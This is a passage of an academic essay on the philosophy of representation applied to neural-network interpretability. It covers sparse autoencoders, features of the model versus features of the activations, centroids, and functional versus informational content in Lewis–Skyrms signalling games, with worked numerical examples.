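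This reply works, but it uses facts about the producer. It also leaves unexplained why the callers' inability to tell eagles from clouds doesn't keep "eagle" out of the content too. The reason may be that a call makes an eagle at least somewhat more likely but has no bearing on whether any eagle present has eaten. By that test, "complaint" stays in the content of the classifier's unit, since the unit's firing makes a complaint more likely.

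Millikan rejects the reading of her theory on which only the consumer matters to content, and her later work gives producers more attention. But she has not conceded that explaining success requires information. In a reply to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who wanted to add an input condition to her theory, she holds that the truth of the representations behind successful behaviour can explain it without reference to natural information.

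The kimu's red-detecting state keeps them away from predators called snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". She asks how else an animal could represent food as food, given that it can't see nutritional value. Papineau thinks the reaction against this result comes from reading too much into the story. If the state only ever triggers an escape from danger, he sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents safety. If it belonged to a general-purpose visual system that also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, its content would be whatever condition let all those behaviours succeed, and that might well be redness.

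If a classifier had a second output for enthusiasm, its exclamation-mark unit would seem to have two meanings. Papineau's treatment of the kimu suggests looking for one condition that suits both outputs, perhaps "strong feeling". As the number of consumers grows, the condition they share may come closer to what the feature responds to. Features in large language models often affect many later computations, so producer-side and consumer-side labels may differ less there than in the review classifier.

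### Features of the activations and features of the model

An alarm call is a single, obvious vehicle, but in a network, researchers have to decide which directions are vehicles before asking what they mean. Some interpretability researchers think this decision too should depend on downstream computation. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which help describe the statistical structure of the activations at some layer, from *features of the model*, which the model's own computation uses. They argue that sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations, when researchers want features of the model.

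This argument concerns vehicles, while Papineau and Millikan are mainly concerned with content. It also has no need of history. A researcher can ask what later layers do with an activation now, without asking why training left them that way. (Papineau notes that some philosophical theories, including theories of signalling, also explain content by successful use without appealing to biological functions.)

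Small examples show how the two kinds of feature come apart. In one, a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and every pair in its data happens to lie on a curve. To make this concrete, let the curve be *y* = *x*² and compare two invented networks:

- Network A computes *x* + *y*.
- Network B computes *x* + *x*² and ignores *y*.

A and B always agree on the data. Given (2, 4), both return 6. But given (2, 1), which is off the curve, A returns 3 and B still returns 6. Only B relies on the relationship between the numbers. At the input, the two networks have identical activations for every data point, so a sparse autoencoder trained there would find the same structure in both, probably a set of elements for different stretches of the curve. We couldn't learn from those activations that the curve matters to B but not to A.

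Real data contain far more relationships than any model of limited size could learn to use. An activation is a transformed input, so many of these relationships survive in it whether or not the model uses them. Completely describing a model's activations may therefore be harder than completely describing the model. A description of the activations may also depend on which data researchers choose, and the features that sparse autoencoders find do vary a lot with the data used to train the autoencoders.

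Defenders of sparse autoencoders can answer that researchers should measure each element's effect on the output and set aside those that have none. That is a reasonable way to remove structure the model doesn't use, but it doesn't help when a dictionary captures what the model does use and divides it into the wrong elements.

### Four coloured shapes

Suppose a layer represents four kinds of picture: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape independently. The natural dictionary has one element for each colour and one for each shape, but a sparse autoencoder with four elements tends to learn one for each combination of colour and shape.

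To see why, suppose an activation is the sum of a colour direction (blue or red) and a shape direction (square or circle), where all four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square then has length √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder can build it from two elements with strength 1 each, or from a single "blue square" element with strength 1.41. Suppose also that the next layer has one unit that goes up for blue and down for red, and another that goes up for squares and down for circles.

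| | Colour and shape as separate elements | One element per coloured shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elements in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Elements active for each picture | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength of active elements | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Connections to the next layer's two units | 4 | 8 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so any penalty on activity, however small, favours the dictionary with one element per coloured shape. A researcher could build the colour-and-shape structure into the autoencoder, but would first need to know it was there, and the activations alone don't reveal it.

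The connections give the opposite result. In the colour-and-shape dictionary, "blue" connects only to the colour unit, while every element of the other dictionary, such as "blue square", has to connect to both units. This is the idea behind a proposed criterion for a model's features, which is to choose the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. Each feature is a node, with an edge to every feature it helps compute, and the best decomposition gives the most structured graph with the fewest edges. A comparable criterion for features of the activations would be to choose the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits, which ignores edges.

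One could argue that the wrong division does little harm. Researchers can still learn from a "red square" element and a "red circle" element that the model represents red things and squares, and they can add the effects of the two to get the effect of red. This gives someone who wants to know which concepts a model represents most of the answer.

The usual rejoinder is that the same defence would work for the network's individual units, since they represent the activation with no error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. If researchers have to examine downstream computation to find the right combinations, they are doing what the dictionary was supposed to do for them. This seems too strong to me, because the dictionary is a better starting point than the units. A person can understand and test a label like "red square", but usually can't do that with a list of a thousand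 unit values.

A division that is too fine can also be useful. Software testers often divide possible inputs into classes and check one or two examples from each. Similarly, if a model treats all its blue squares alike, a researcher can study its behaviour by examining four cases instead of thousands of pictures. At the extreme, a dictionary could contain one element for every picture in the data. Even a dictionary this fine may be appropriate for things a model has memorised, such as celebrities' dates of birth.

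The wrong division matters when researchers want to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs rather than just describe it on familiar ones. Suppose the autoencoder's training data contained no red circles. A dictionary of coloured shapes would have no element for them, and someone relying on it might expect the model to fail on one. But the model uses colour and shape separately, so it would handle a red circle correctly.

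Dictionaries can also differ from the model in resolution. Suppose the model covers a curved set of activations with 100 directions, coarsely in most places and finely in a few that matter for later computation. A sparse autoencoder with 500 elements might spread them along the curve according to where the data lie. Its dictionary would then be finer than the model over most of the curve and coarser at the points that matter. In the language model GPT-2, autoencoders trained on the earliest activations do find a set of elements like this, which divide up a token's position in the text.

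### Ten units and one useful direction

Another example involves information that exists only as a by-product of computing something else. A network has to calculate *x*² using ten hidden units, each of which outputs zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Here is one way to do it for *x* between 0 and 10. Unit *i* computes max(0, *x* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to 9, and the output is

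1 × (unit 0) + 2 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + … + 2 × (unit 9).

For *x* = 3, the hidden activation is (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The network is exact at whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 between them.

The activation has ten dimensions, but the output depends on only one direction, given by the weights (1, 2, 2, …, 2). If we replace the activation (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) with (5, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), the output is 5 + 2 + 2, which is still 9. We could change the activation in nine independent directions without affecting the output.

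A method that uses only the activations can't account for how much each direction affects later computation. Unit 0 varies from 0 to 10 across the data and unit 9 only from 0 to 1, so a method that minimizes reconstruction error will prioritize unit 0. But the output weights give unit 9 twice as much influence as unit 0 for the same amount of activity.

In a network this small, anyone can read the output weights. The problem becomes serious when a layer runs many such calculations at once. For example, a layer of 40,000 units might compute 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten units. The functions have to share units, so the ten-dimensional spaces they occupy overlap, and in each space perhaps one direction matters. An autoencoder would find many directions that belong to one subtask or another. These might look interpretable, because each would be active on related inputs, but their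 connections to the next layer would look disordered.

A label such as "squaring" would not be badly wrong for these directions, since they are at least active when the network needs *x*². But it would not distinguish the directions that the network uses from those that make no difference, and steering along one of the latter would have no effect.

### Methods that take later computation into account

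Several methods try to find features of the model by including information about what happens downstream. The simplest change is to the autoencoder's training objective. An ordinary sparse autoencoder replaces the activation *a* with a reconstruction *â* and minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|,

where the *zᵢ* are the strengths of the dictionary elements and λ sets the penalty on activity. An *end-to-end sparse autoencoder* instead feeds *â* to the later layers and minimises the difference between the model's original output and its new output, plus the same penalty. In the squaring network, replacing (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) with (5, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) adds 5 to the ordinary reconstruction error (2² + 1²) but nothing to the end-to-end error. The end-to-end autoencoder therefore has no incentive to spend elements on the nine idle directions, or on the hour in the review classifier.

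However, a reconstruction could produce the right output through different computations from the ones the model normally uses. Researchers can reduce this risk by also penalising differences in later layers' activations. Neither version solves the problem of the coloured shapes. Both dictionaries reconstruct those activations perfectly, so both give the right output, and the penalty on activity still favours one element per coloured shape.

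A *transcoder* learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a few active elements from a large set. Its elements therefore describe what the layer does to its input, whereas an autoencoder's elements describe a state. For the squaring network, a transcoder would not need to reconstruct the ten hidden units. But it would build its own version of *x*² from simple elements much like those units, so it would probably still need several of them for what the network treats as one quantity.

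Researchers can also decompose several layers at once and penalise connections between features in different layers. This comes closest to the simplest-graph criterion, and it can give the right answer for the coloured shapes. If the penalty is 1 for each unit of activity and *k* for each connection, the total is 2 + 4*k* for the separate colour and shape elements and 1.41 + 8*k* for the combined elements. The separate elements have the lower total if *k* is above about 0.15. However, researchers have to choose *k*, and nothing in the network determines what it should be.

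*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a network's weights into simpler components that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs only a few of them to process any given input. The weights, unlike a sample of activations, determine what the network would do on any input. The drawback is that there are many more weights than activations. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units have 1,000 activations each, but a million weights between them.

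This approach may also favour unexpected divisions. In the coloured-shape network, let *p* be the colour unit's value (1 for blue, −1 for red) and *q* the shape unit's value (1 for square, −1 for circle). If the weights are divided into one component that computes *p* and another that computes *q*, every picture needs both. The components could instead compute *s* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and *d* = (*p* − *q*)/2, with *p* recovered as *s* + *d* and *q* as *s* − *d*. For blue squares and red circles *d* is zero, and for the other two kinds *s* is zero, so each picture needs only one component. A method that minimises the number of components per input would therefore select *s* and *d*, even though hardly anyone would call "both blue and square, or neither" the model's concept. Decomposing the later layers at the same time might reverse this result.

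A more basic problem with using weights as a guide to meaning is that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates As from Bs without knowing what As and Bs are. The same weights might sort harmless photographs in one setting and medical scans in another, and be safe in only one of them. In Papineau's schema, the weights can show how the consumer responds to a state, but the content is a condition in the world under which that response succeeds. To find that condition, we need to know the inputs and the task. A consumer-side theory of content therefore gives no reason to ignore the network's inputs.

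### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) apply the familiar tools to a different object. They say that a network has a feature only if it extracts a common representation for inputs that share a characteristic, and that representation influences the network's later behaviour. They call a characteristic that the network extracts but never uses *spurious*.

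They argue that a separation between two kinds of input in the activations is necessary but not sufficient for a network to treat them as distinct features. It is not sufficient because a later layer whose weights are all zero would erase any difference between them. Their argument that it is necessary is weaker, because it assumes that a network which treats two sets of inputs differently must have a single unit that is active for only one of them. The difference could instead lie in combinations of units.

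Their alternative to the activation is the *centroid*. Take a part of the network that turns inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … into outputs *f*₁, *f*₂, …. The centroid is a list with one entry for each input, and entry *i* is

μ*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* ∂*fⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*,

the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as *xᵢ* increases. In a network of simple threshold units, the formula that links input to output is the same throughout a region of possible inputs and changes at the region's boundary. The centroid summarises the formula in force for a given input. The hypothesis is that a network's features are directions in the space of centroids.

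Centroids leave out information that later computation doesn't use. For example, let *u* be 1 when the review classifier's exclamation-mark unit fires and 0 otherwise, let *h* be the hour, and let a later unit compute max(0, 2*u* − 1). The centroid is (2, 0) when the exclamation-mark unit fires and (0, 0) when it is silent. The hour affects neither centroid, so a probe trained on centroids can't recover it, although a probe trained on activations can.

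Walker and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing, each with one of ten colours added. They varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing, and trained five networks at each level. Probes could recover the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task. They could recover it from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant. The comparison is well designed because the researchers controlled whether colour could help. However, they inferred that the networks ignored random colours and did not check this by changing the colours.

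The results on larger models are encouraging, if less direct:

- Sparse autoencoders trained on centroids from the image model DINOv2 gave features that were better for classifying new images, and that were active on more of them, than features from ordinary activations.
- Most of these features also had close counterparts in the newer model DINOv3. Many of the features from ordinary activations had only weak ones, with a similarity of about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is identical.
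- In GPT2-Large, earlier researchers had found a neuron responsible for predicting the word "an" by testing every neuron in turn. A score based on changes in the centroid put that neuron at about the 99.8th percentile of its layer.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did better at telling true from false statements when they used centroids.

Walker and colleagues take the last result as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. It could also mean that centroids make plausibility and truth harder to tell apart. Features may recur across models or help to classify images without being used by the original model.

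Centroids can miss information that a network uses. If a later layer computes 2*u* + 3*h*, the centroid is (2, 3) for every review, so a probe can't recover *u* or *h* from it. Adding up the outputs can also hide effects. If the unit's firing raises the complaint score by 2 and lowers the non-complaint score by 2, the sum doesn't change, so the entry for *u* is zero. Walker and colleagues also leave aside a second quantity, the radius, which helps determine where each region lies. Despite these gaps, centroids are still worth using alongside other evidence, because they take only 10–15% longer to extract than activations.

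### Is there one set of features to find?

All these methods assume that the model has its own features, which a good enough method would uncover. But a network may have no unique set of computational primitives, the basic quantities it uses to compute its answers. Training reduces the network's error without requiring it to follow a clean algorithm, and several algorithms may describe the result about equally well.

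Even very small networks have been difficult to pin down. The best-known case is *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face: with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that a small network trained on this task turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. Adding two angles in this form requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

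The researchers ran the network's middle layer on every possible pair of numbers and showed that multiplication describes its results well. They didn't explain how a layer of simple threshold units manages to multiply. One of them later suggested that it uses the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4,

and approximates each square with straight segments, much as the ten-unit network does. Further work on modular addition found a different mechanism. The layer approximates the integral of a trigonometric function, and the integral happens to have the right value.

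Critics of the search for true features can point out that researchers needed three attempts to understand one layer of a toy network, even with complete access and exhaustive testing. This is a strong reason to doubt claims to have found the primitives of a large language model. It is weaker evidence that no such primitives exist, because researchers gave up the explanation by squares when they found a better one.

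The case also shows that consumer-side labels can be more fragile for single units than for a whole layer. A single unit helps to approximate a square under the explanation by squares, but contributes one slice of a sum under the explanation by integration. Under both explanations, the layer as a whole supplies later computation with the cosine and sine of the summed angle, so its label stays the same.

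## Two kinds of content in signalling games

Producer-side and consumer-side theories are usually rival accounts of a state's one correct content. Signalling games are simple enough that we can calculate both kinds of content for the same signal and see where they differ.

### The games of Lewis and Skyrms

The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in a 1969 book on convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain them in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, using his example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but he can't prepare the defences. Paul Revere can prepare them, but he can see only the church tower. So they agree on a code: one lantern if by land, two if by sea.

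A Lewis game has four parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability
- a sender, who observes the state and follows a rule that assigns a message to each state
- a receiver, who observes only the message and follows a rule that assigns an act to each message
- a payoff to each of them for every combination of act and state

A pair of rules is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither party can gain by changing only its own rule. The lantern code and the reverse code are both equilibria. Another is *pooling*, in which the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere ignores the tower and makes whatever preparations are best on average. Revere then learns nothing from the lantern, but neither man can improve matters alone.

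Lewis assumed rational players who know a lot about each other. Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection or trial-and-error learning. In a typical model of this kind, members of a population take turns as sender and receiver, and rules that do better than average become more common. With two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, a working code reliably evolves. When one state is much more likely than the other, populations often end up pooling, because always doing what suits the common state succeeds most of the time. Senders and receivers in these models don't have to understand anything, so in principle they could be bacteria, brain regions or layers of a network.

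### Informational content

For Skyrms, the informational content of a message *M* is a list with one entry for each state *Sᵢ*:

log₂ [*P*(*Sᵢ* | *M*) / *P*(*Sᵢ*)].

The entry is positive if the message makes the state more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch gives the example of an alarm call with the content (1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32), where the states are an eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator. If all four were equally likely beforehand, the call makes an eagle twice as likely and a leopard slightly more likely.

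In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) use a simpler list, the probabilities *P*(*Sᵢ* | *M*) themselves. For the same call, these are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). This list gives the probabilities after the message, whereas Skyrms's gives how far the message moves them. Even a message that changes no probabilities has a list of this simpler kind, so Shea and colleagues stipulate that such a message has no informational content.

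On either definition, informational content depends only on how likely the states are and on the sender's rule, so every message would keep its informational content even if the receiver always responded with the worst possible act. This makes sense if the goal is to know what an observer could learn from a message, but it leaves out how the receiver uses the message, which is what consumer-side theorists care about.

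These probabilities also depend on which cases we count, as the example of the review classifier and its 40 delighted customers showed. Mann (2018), in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, argues that the relevant cases are those that the signal's consumer met while learning and that shaped its present responses. On this view, even informational content depends partly on the consumer. For a network, the relevant cases would presumably be the training data.

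### Functional content and the bottleneck game

Shea and colleagues define a second kind of content, which records how far each state helps to keep sender and receiver using a message as they do. A message has *functional content* only if some selection process maintains the system at an equilibrium, and only if the receiver responds differently to at least one other message. The calculation goes as follows:

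1. Find each party's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all messages and always performs the single act that is best for the receiver on average.
2. For each state in which the sender sends *M*, subtract the baseline from the payoff that results. Take the smaller of the two parties' differences, or zero if either party fails to beat its baseline.
3. Multiply by *P*(*Sᵢ* | *M*).
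4. Divide by the total, so that the entries add up to 1.

Their bottleneck game has three equally likely states but only two messages. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4 |

Without messages, the receiver does best by always choosing act 3, so the baseline payoff is 4. With two messages, the best arrangement is to send message 1 in states 1 and 2, and message 2 in state 3. The receiver responds to message 1 with act 1 and to message 2 with act 3, which gives an average payoff of (7 + 4 + 10)/3 = 7. Act 2 would be better in state 2, but the receiver can't distinguish state 2 from state 1, and after message 1 the average payoff is 5.5 for act 1 and only 3 for act 2.

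| Message 1 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informational content (probability given the message) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Payoff from act 1 | 7 | 4 | not sent |
| Payoff above the baseline of 4 | 3 | 0 | not sent |
| Weighted by probability | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Functional content | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the informational content of message 1 is "state 1 or state 2", while its functional content is "state 1". For message 2, both contents are (0, 0, 1).

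Now suppose the receiver responds to message 1 with act 3 and to message 2 with act 1, the worst choices available. The average payoff falls to 0.67. Message 1 still has the informational content (0.5, 0.5, 0), but it has no functional content, because the receiver could do better by changing its rule.

The game is easy to turn into a network. Suppose a network reads emails sent to a shop. A third ask for a refund, a third report a late parcel and a third place an order. The network has to choose one of three standard replies, and training rewards it according to the payoff table. A single hidden unit, which can only be on or off, sits between its lower and upper layers. If training finds the best solution, the unit will be on for refunds and late parcels, and the upper layers will choose reply 1 when it is on.

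A researcher who reads the emails that turn the unit on will label it "refund or late parcel". Its functional content is "refund", since reply 1 suits refund requests and late-parcel emails get the same reply only because the unit can't separate the two. But "refund" is a poor guide to which emails turn the unit on, because half of them don't ask for a refund.

Changing only the receiver can change functional content. Shea and colleagues consider a game with three equally likely states, in which the payoff is 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender again uses one message for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds to it with either act 1 or act 2. The baseline payoff is 1/3. If the probability of act 1 is 60%, the functional content is (0.8, 0.2, 0). At 70%, the payoff in state 2 drops below the baseline, and the functional content becomes (1, 0, 0). The informational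 content is (0.5, 0.5, 0) in both cases.

Functional content depends on the sender as well as the consumer. It gives weight only to states in which the sender sends the message, and more weight to those in which it does so often.

### A mating signal that can be false

Functional content is most useful for explaining how a signal can be false. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which males signal their quality to females. A female receives a payoff of 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing. A male receives 2 if he mates and 1 if he doesn't, whatever his quality. He can also send a signal, which reduces his payoff by 1/4 if he is of high quality and by 1/2 if he is of low quality.

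In one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and some of the low-quality males send the signal, and females accept half of those who send it. A low-quality male expects 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 from signalling, the same as he would get by staying quiet. A female who receives the signal is indifferent between accepting and rejecting him only if half of the males who send it are high-quality, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a quarter of all males are high-quality, a third of the low-quality ones must send it.

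The informational content of the signal, in the order high quality, low quality, is therefore (0.5, 0.5), which rules nothing out. Without signals, females would refuse everyone in this setting, so the baseline for working out functional content is 1 for both sexes. When a high-quality male sends the signal, the female gets 1.5 on average and he gets 1.25 after the deduction for signalling, so both do better than the baseline. When a low-quality male sends it, the female gets only 0.5. The functional content is therefore (1, 0), or "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues count this as deception if the female accepts him and as attempted deception if she refuses.

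Skyrms defines a weaker notion, misinformation, which occurs whenever a signal raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. Any message that groups states together misinforms in this sense. In the bottleneck game, message 1 raises the probabilities of states 1 and 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and only one of them can be actual. Shea and colleagues don't think misinformation is enough for falsehood.

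They describe the mating game as their first case in which a signal is sometimes false. But their definition seems to make message 1 false in the bottleneck game too, whenever the sender sends it in state 2. Nobody is deceiving anyone in that game, since sender and receiver have the same payoffs. Falsehood without deception may be the more relevant kind for neural networks. The hidden unit would misrepresent every late-parcel email as a refund request, even though the network performed as well as one binary unit allows.

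### Birch's alternative

Skyrms also derives propositional content, the kind that can be true or false, from informational content. On his account, a message means that the actual state is one of those it doesn't rule out. A message rules out a state only if the sender never sends it in that state. Birch points out that such a message can therefore never be false, like a signal that carries information in Dretske's strict sense.

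Birch's remedy is to define a signal's propositional content as the information it would carry at the *separating equilibrium* nearest to the population's present state. At a separating equilibrium, every state of the world has its own message. If no separating equilibrium exists, Birch looks for the smallest change in costs or payoffs that would create one.

He applies this to the Philip Sidney game, in which a sender who may be needy or healthy can ask a relative for help, at some loss to itself. In one equilibrium, needy senders always ask, healthy ones sometimes do, and the relative sometimes helps. The nearest separating equilibrium is usually one where only needy senders ask, so the request means "I am needy" and is false when a healthy sender makes it.

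The mating game gives a similar result. If females always accepted males who signalled, a low-quality male would gain 1 by signalling, so a signalling cost above 1 would deter him. Only high-quality males would then signal, and the content would be "high quality", as it is on Shea and colleagues' account. Birch prefers his approach to one that treats false signals as malfunctions, because an animal that deceives another may be functioning properly.

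But sometimes there is no single nearest separating equilibrium. Birch imagines 100 states and 99 signals, with one signal covering the last two states. If the animals had another signal, it could come to indicate either of those states, and nothing determines which one the old signal would keep.

The bottleneck game has the same structure, although its payoffs may determine the answer. Suppose the players had a third message. Message 1 already produces the best act for state 1, so the sender would have no reason to change its message there. In state 2, the sender would gain by switching to the new message once the receiver had learned to respond with act 2. If so, the sender would still use message 1 for state 1, and the message's content on Birch's theory would match its functional content. For the email network, the equivalent question is what the unit would mean if the network had a second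 one. Someone could train the wider network, but perhaps neither of its units would be a clear counterpart of the original.

In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga objects that Birch's account still leaves no room for error in a population that has reached a separating equilibrium. He raises a similar objection to a later proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who determine a signal's content by its use in contexts where sender and receiver have a common interest. On that view, error is impossible once a game of common interest reaches equilibrium. This would be a serious drawback in applying the view to neural networks, whose layers always have a common interest, if they have interests at all.

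### How to divide up the states

All these definitions start from a list of states, and Birch admits that he has no principled way to choose them. For example, vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. This is an error if the model treats leopards and cheetahs as separate states, but not if it groups them into one state, "large cat". Artiga divides this *partition problem* into the questions of how many states a model should have and what each state should stand for in the world.

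Artiga thinks any account of how to choose the states in a signalling game faces a dilemma. If the modeller is free to choose them, then what a monkey's call means depends on the modeller's interests. If some objective fact determines the right states, such as which differences matter for the monkeys' survival, then whoever states that fact has probably already assumed a theory of meaning, in which case the game can't also provide one.

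His main target is the idea that meaning is a kind of information, although he says that functional content may share some of the difficulties. Functional content does share this one. If we merge states 1 and 2 of the bottleneck game, act 1 has an average payoff of 5.5 in the merged state, which is above the baseline. The functional content of message 1 is then the merged state, so the message is never false.

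Birch mentions in a footnote a suggestion to count two states as the same if they give the same payoffs whatever anyone does. He worries that payoffs in nature depend on so many small differences that hardly any population would come close to a separating equilibrium. Neural networks seem like an easier case because the training objective specifies the payoffs.

The two kinds of content differ in the review classifier. Suppose the exclamation-mark unit alone determines the verdict, and a correct verdict has a payoff of 1. The payoffs depend only on which of two states holds, complaint or non-complaint. Without the unit, the classifier would do best by always answering "not a complaint", which is right 70% of the time and so has an average payoff of 0.7. When the unit fires, its informational content is (0.8, 0.2), in the order complaint, non-complaint, and its functional content is (1, 0),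 because the payoff then exceeds 0.7 only if the review is a complaint.

That result favours the label "complaint" only among the candidates considered, which did not include "exclamation marks". If we divide the reviews into four states, according to whether they are complaints and whether they have repeated exclamation marks, the functional content becomes "complaint with repeated exclamation marks". The functional content therefore depends heavily on how we choose the states, as Artiga would expect.

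If payoffs determined the states for a language model trained to predict the next token, two passages with the same next token would count as the same state, however different their subjects, because any prediction would earn the same reward on both. No state would correspond to a passage being about the Golden Gate Bridge, so no feature could have that as its functional content. Researchers who want such states would have to add them for reasons other than payoffs.

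Artiga compares signalling games to the MONIAC, a machine that modelled the British economy with water flowing between tanks. Economists could learn about money from the machine without believing that money is water. In the same way, information in a signalling game may still help us study meaning without being the same thing as meaning.

### Layers as senders and receivers

Machine-learning researchers already build signalling games out of neural networks. In a common version, described in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), one network takes an object as input and produces a message. A second network receives the message and picks an object from a set of candidates, and researchers train both networks on whether it picked the right object. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of languages that emerged in such games, points out that researchers can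 treat the sender and receiver as a single network with a discrete bottleneck and train it by backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error). The email network is a small example of this kind of network.

In most networks, though, nobody has designed one part as a sender and another as a receiver. The parts do share a training objective, so there is no equivalent of the low-quality male, and we don't need to take the smaller of two payoffs. Godfrey-Smith (2013), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, similarly observes that conflicts of interest matter less for signals inside a single animal, but the sender, the sign and the receiver are harder to tell apart.

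The same difficulty arises in networks, where every layer both reads and writes. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a receiver is not just everything downstream of a supposed representation. If we calculate functional content from the network's final payoff, we ignore this warning, because we treat all the later layers as one receiver.

A similar problem is what counts as a message. *Signaling in the Brain* discusses whether the senders and receivers in a brain are neurons, synapses or even other cells, and interpretability researchers must likewise choose between units, directions and whole layers. A Lewis game usually has a few separate messages, whereas an activation may contain hundreds of active features at once. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reports an argument that a receiver may respond to a combination of signal parts without any part having a meaning of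 its own. A network could do the same with features, in which case we could assign functional content to the activation but not to each feature in it.

Functional content also requires an equilibrium, and training may not reach one. Researchers may stop training while the error is still falling, and after that no selection process maintains the weights. If we apply the definition strictly, features in such a network have no functional content.

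This may be a reason to relax the definition rather than give up the analogy. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe games in which populations circle around an equilibrium, or have no equilibrium to reach, and still send and use informative signals. It would be odd to say those signals have no function. For a network, one could instead ask which inputs during training favoured keeping both a feature and the later layers' response to it.

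Some representations may not be messages. In *Representation Without Informative Signalling*, Viera argues that the body clock of mammals represents the time of day and keeps behaviour in step with it, but that its output signals don't transmit the time to the systems they control. If he is right, a search for senders and receivers could miss part of what a system represents.

### Choosing the baseline

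We must also decide what counts as having no signal. Shea and colleagues let the receiver adopt the policy that works best without messages. In a network, this would mean retraining the later layers without the feature. Ablation usually alters only the feature, in one of several ways, and leaves the later layers unchanged.

The choice affects the result even in the bottleneck game. In the email network, holding the unit at "off" makes the upper layers choose reply 3 every time. If we compare scores for the same kind of email before and after the change, the score drops from 7 to 2 for refund requests and from 4 to 0 for late-parcel emails.

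| Baseline for message 1 | Gain in state 1 | Gain in state 2 | Functional content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average payoff of the best single act (4) | 3 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Average payoff of choosing acts at random (3.78) | 3.22 | 0.22 | (0.94, 0.06, 0) |
| Payoff of act 3 in the same state (2 or 0) | 5 | 4 | (0.56, 0.44, 0) |

If we fixed the unit "on" instead, the network would treat refunds and late parcels exactly as before, and neither would show any gain.

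Functional content is supposed to reflect which states help to stabilise the use of a message, so state 2 should get some weight. It helps to keep the sender's rule in place, because a sender that switched to message 2 in state 2 would get 0 instead of 4. Its effect on the receiver is mixed, because in state 2 act 1 does better than act 3, but act 2 does better than both.

Alarm calls show a more serious problem with using one average as the baseline for every state. Suppose again that a vervet's payoff is −1,000 for ignoring an eagle and −1 for looking up, and that an eagle is near on one occasion in 10,000. Without calls, the best policy is never to look up, which gives an average payoff of −0.1. A monkey that hears the call and looks up gets −1, even when looking up saves it from an eagle. Since −1 is below −0.1, the call has no functional content under the formula. Yet Shea and colleagues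 treat vervet alarm calls as among the simplest examples of functional content.

They acknowledge that their baseline gives no functional content in some games where signals are costly, and they suggest a more local baseline as a possible fix. Comparing payoffs within the same state works well for the alarm call. Looking up changes the payoff from −1,000 to −1 when an eagle is near, and from 0 to −1 when there is no eagle, so the functional content is "eagle".

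Neural networks need a baseline of this kind because some inputs are much harder than others. Suppose a language model's average error without a particular feature is 3 bits, and the feature reduces the error on rare surnames from 12 bits to 8. Measured against the average, the feature shows no benefit on surnames, since 8 bits is still above 3, although it may exist only because it helps with them.

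With the same-state baseline, the bottleneck unit has functional content (0.56, 0.44, 0), which is close to its informational content. The results for the mating signal and the review classifier don't change. A female who accepts a low-quality male does worse than if she had refused him, and a classifier that calls a delighted review a complaint does worse than if it had ignored the exclamation marks.

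## Views that require both ends, or refuse a single definition

In a signalling game, one message can have both an informational content and a functional content, but a researcher who labels a feature usually wants a single content. Some philosophers hope to get one from a definition that sets conditions on both the producer and the consumer of a state. Others think no single definition will work, because researchers use "representation" in several kinds of work that have different requirements for the term.

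### Shea's input condition

Nicholas Shea argued in *Consumers need information* (2007) that consumer-side theories leave something out. On those theories, a state's content is the condition that made its consumer's responses succeed. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, breaks Shea's argument into steps:

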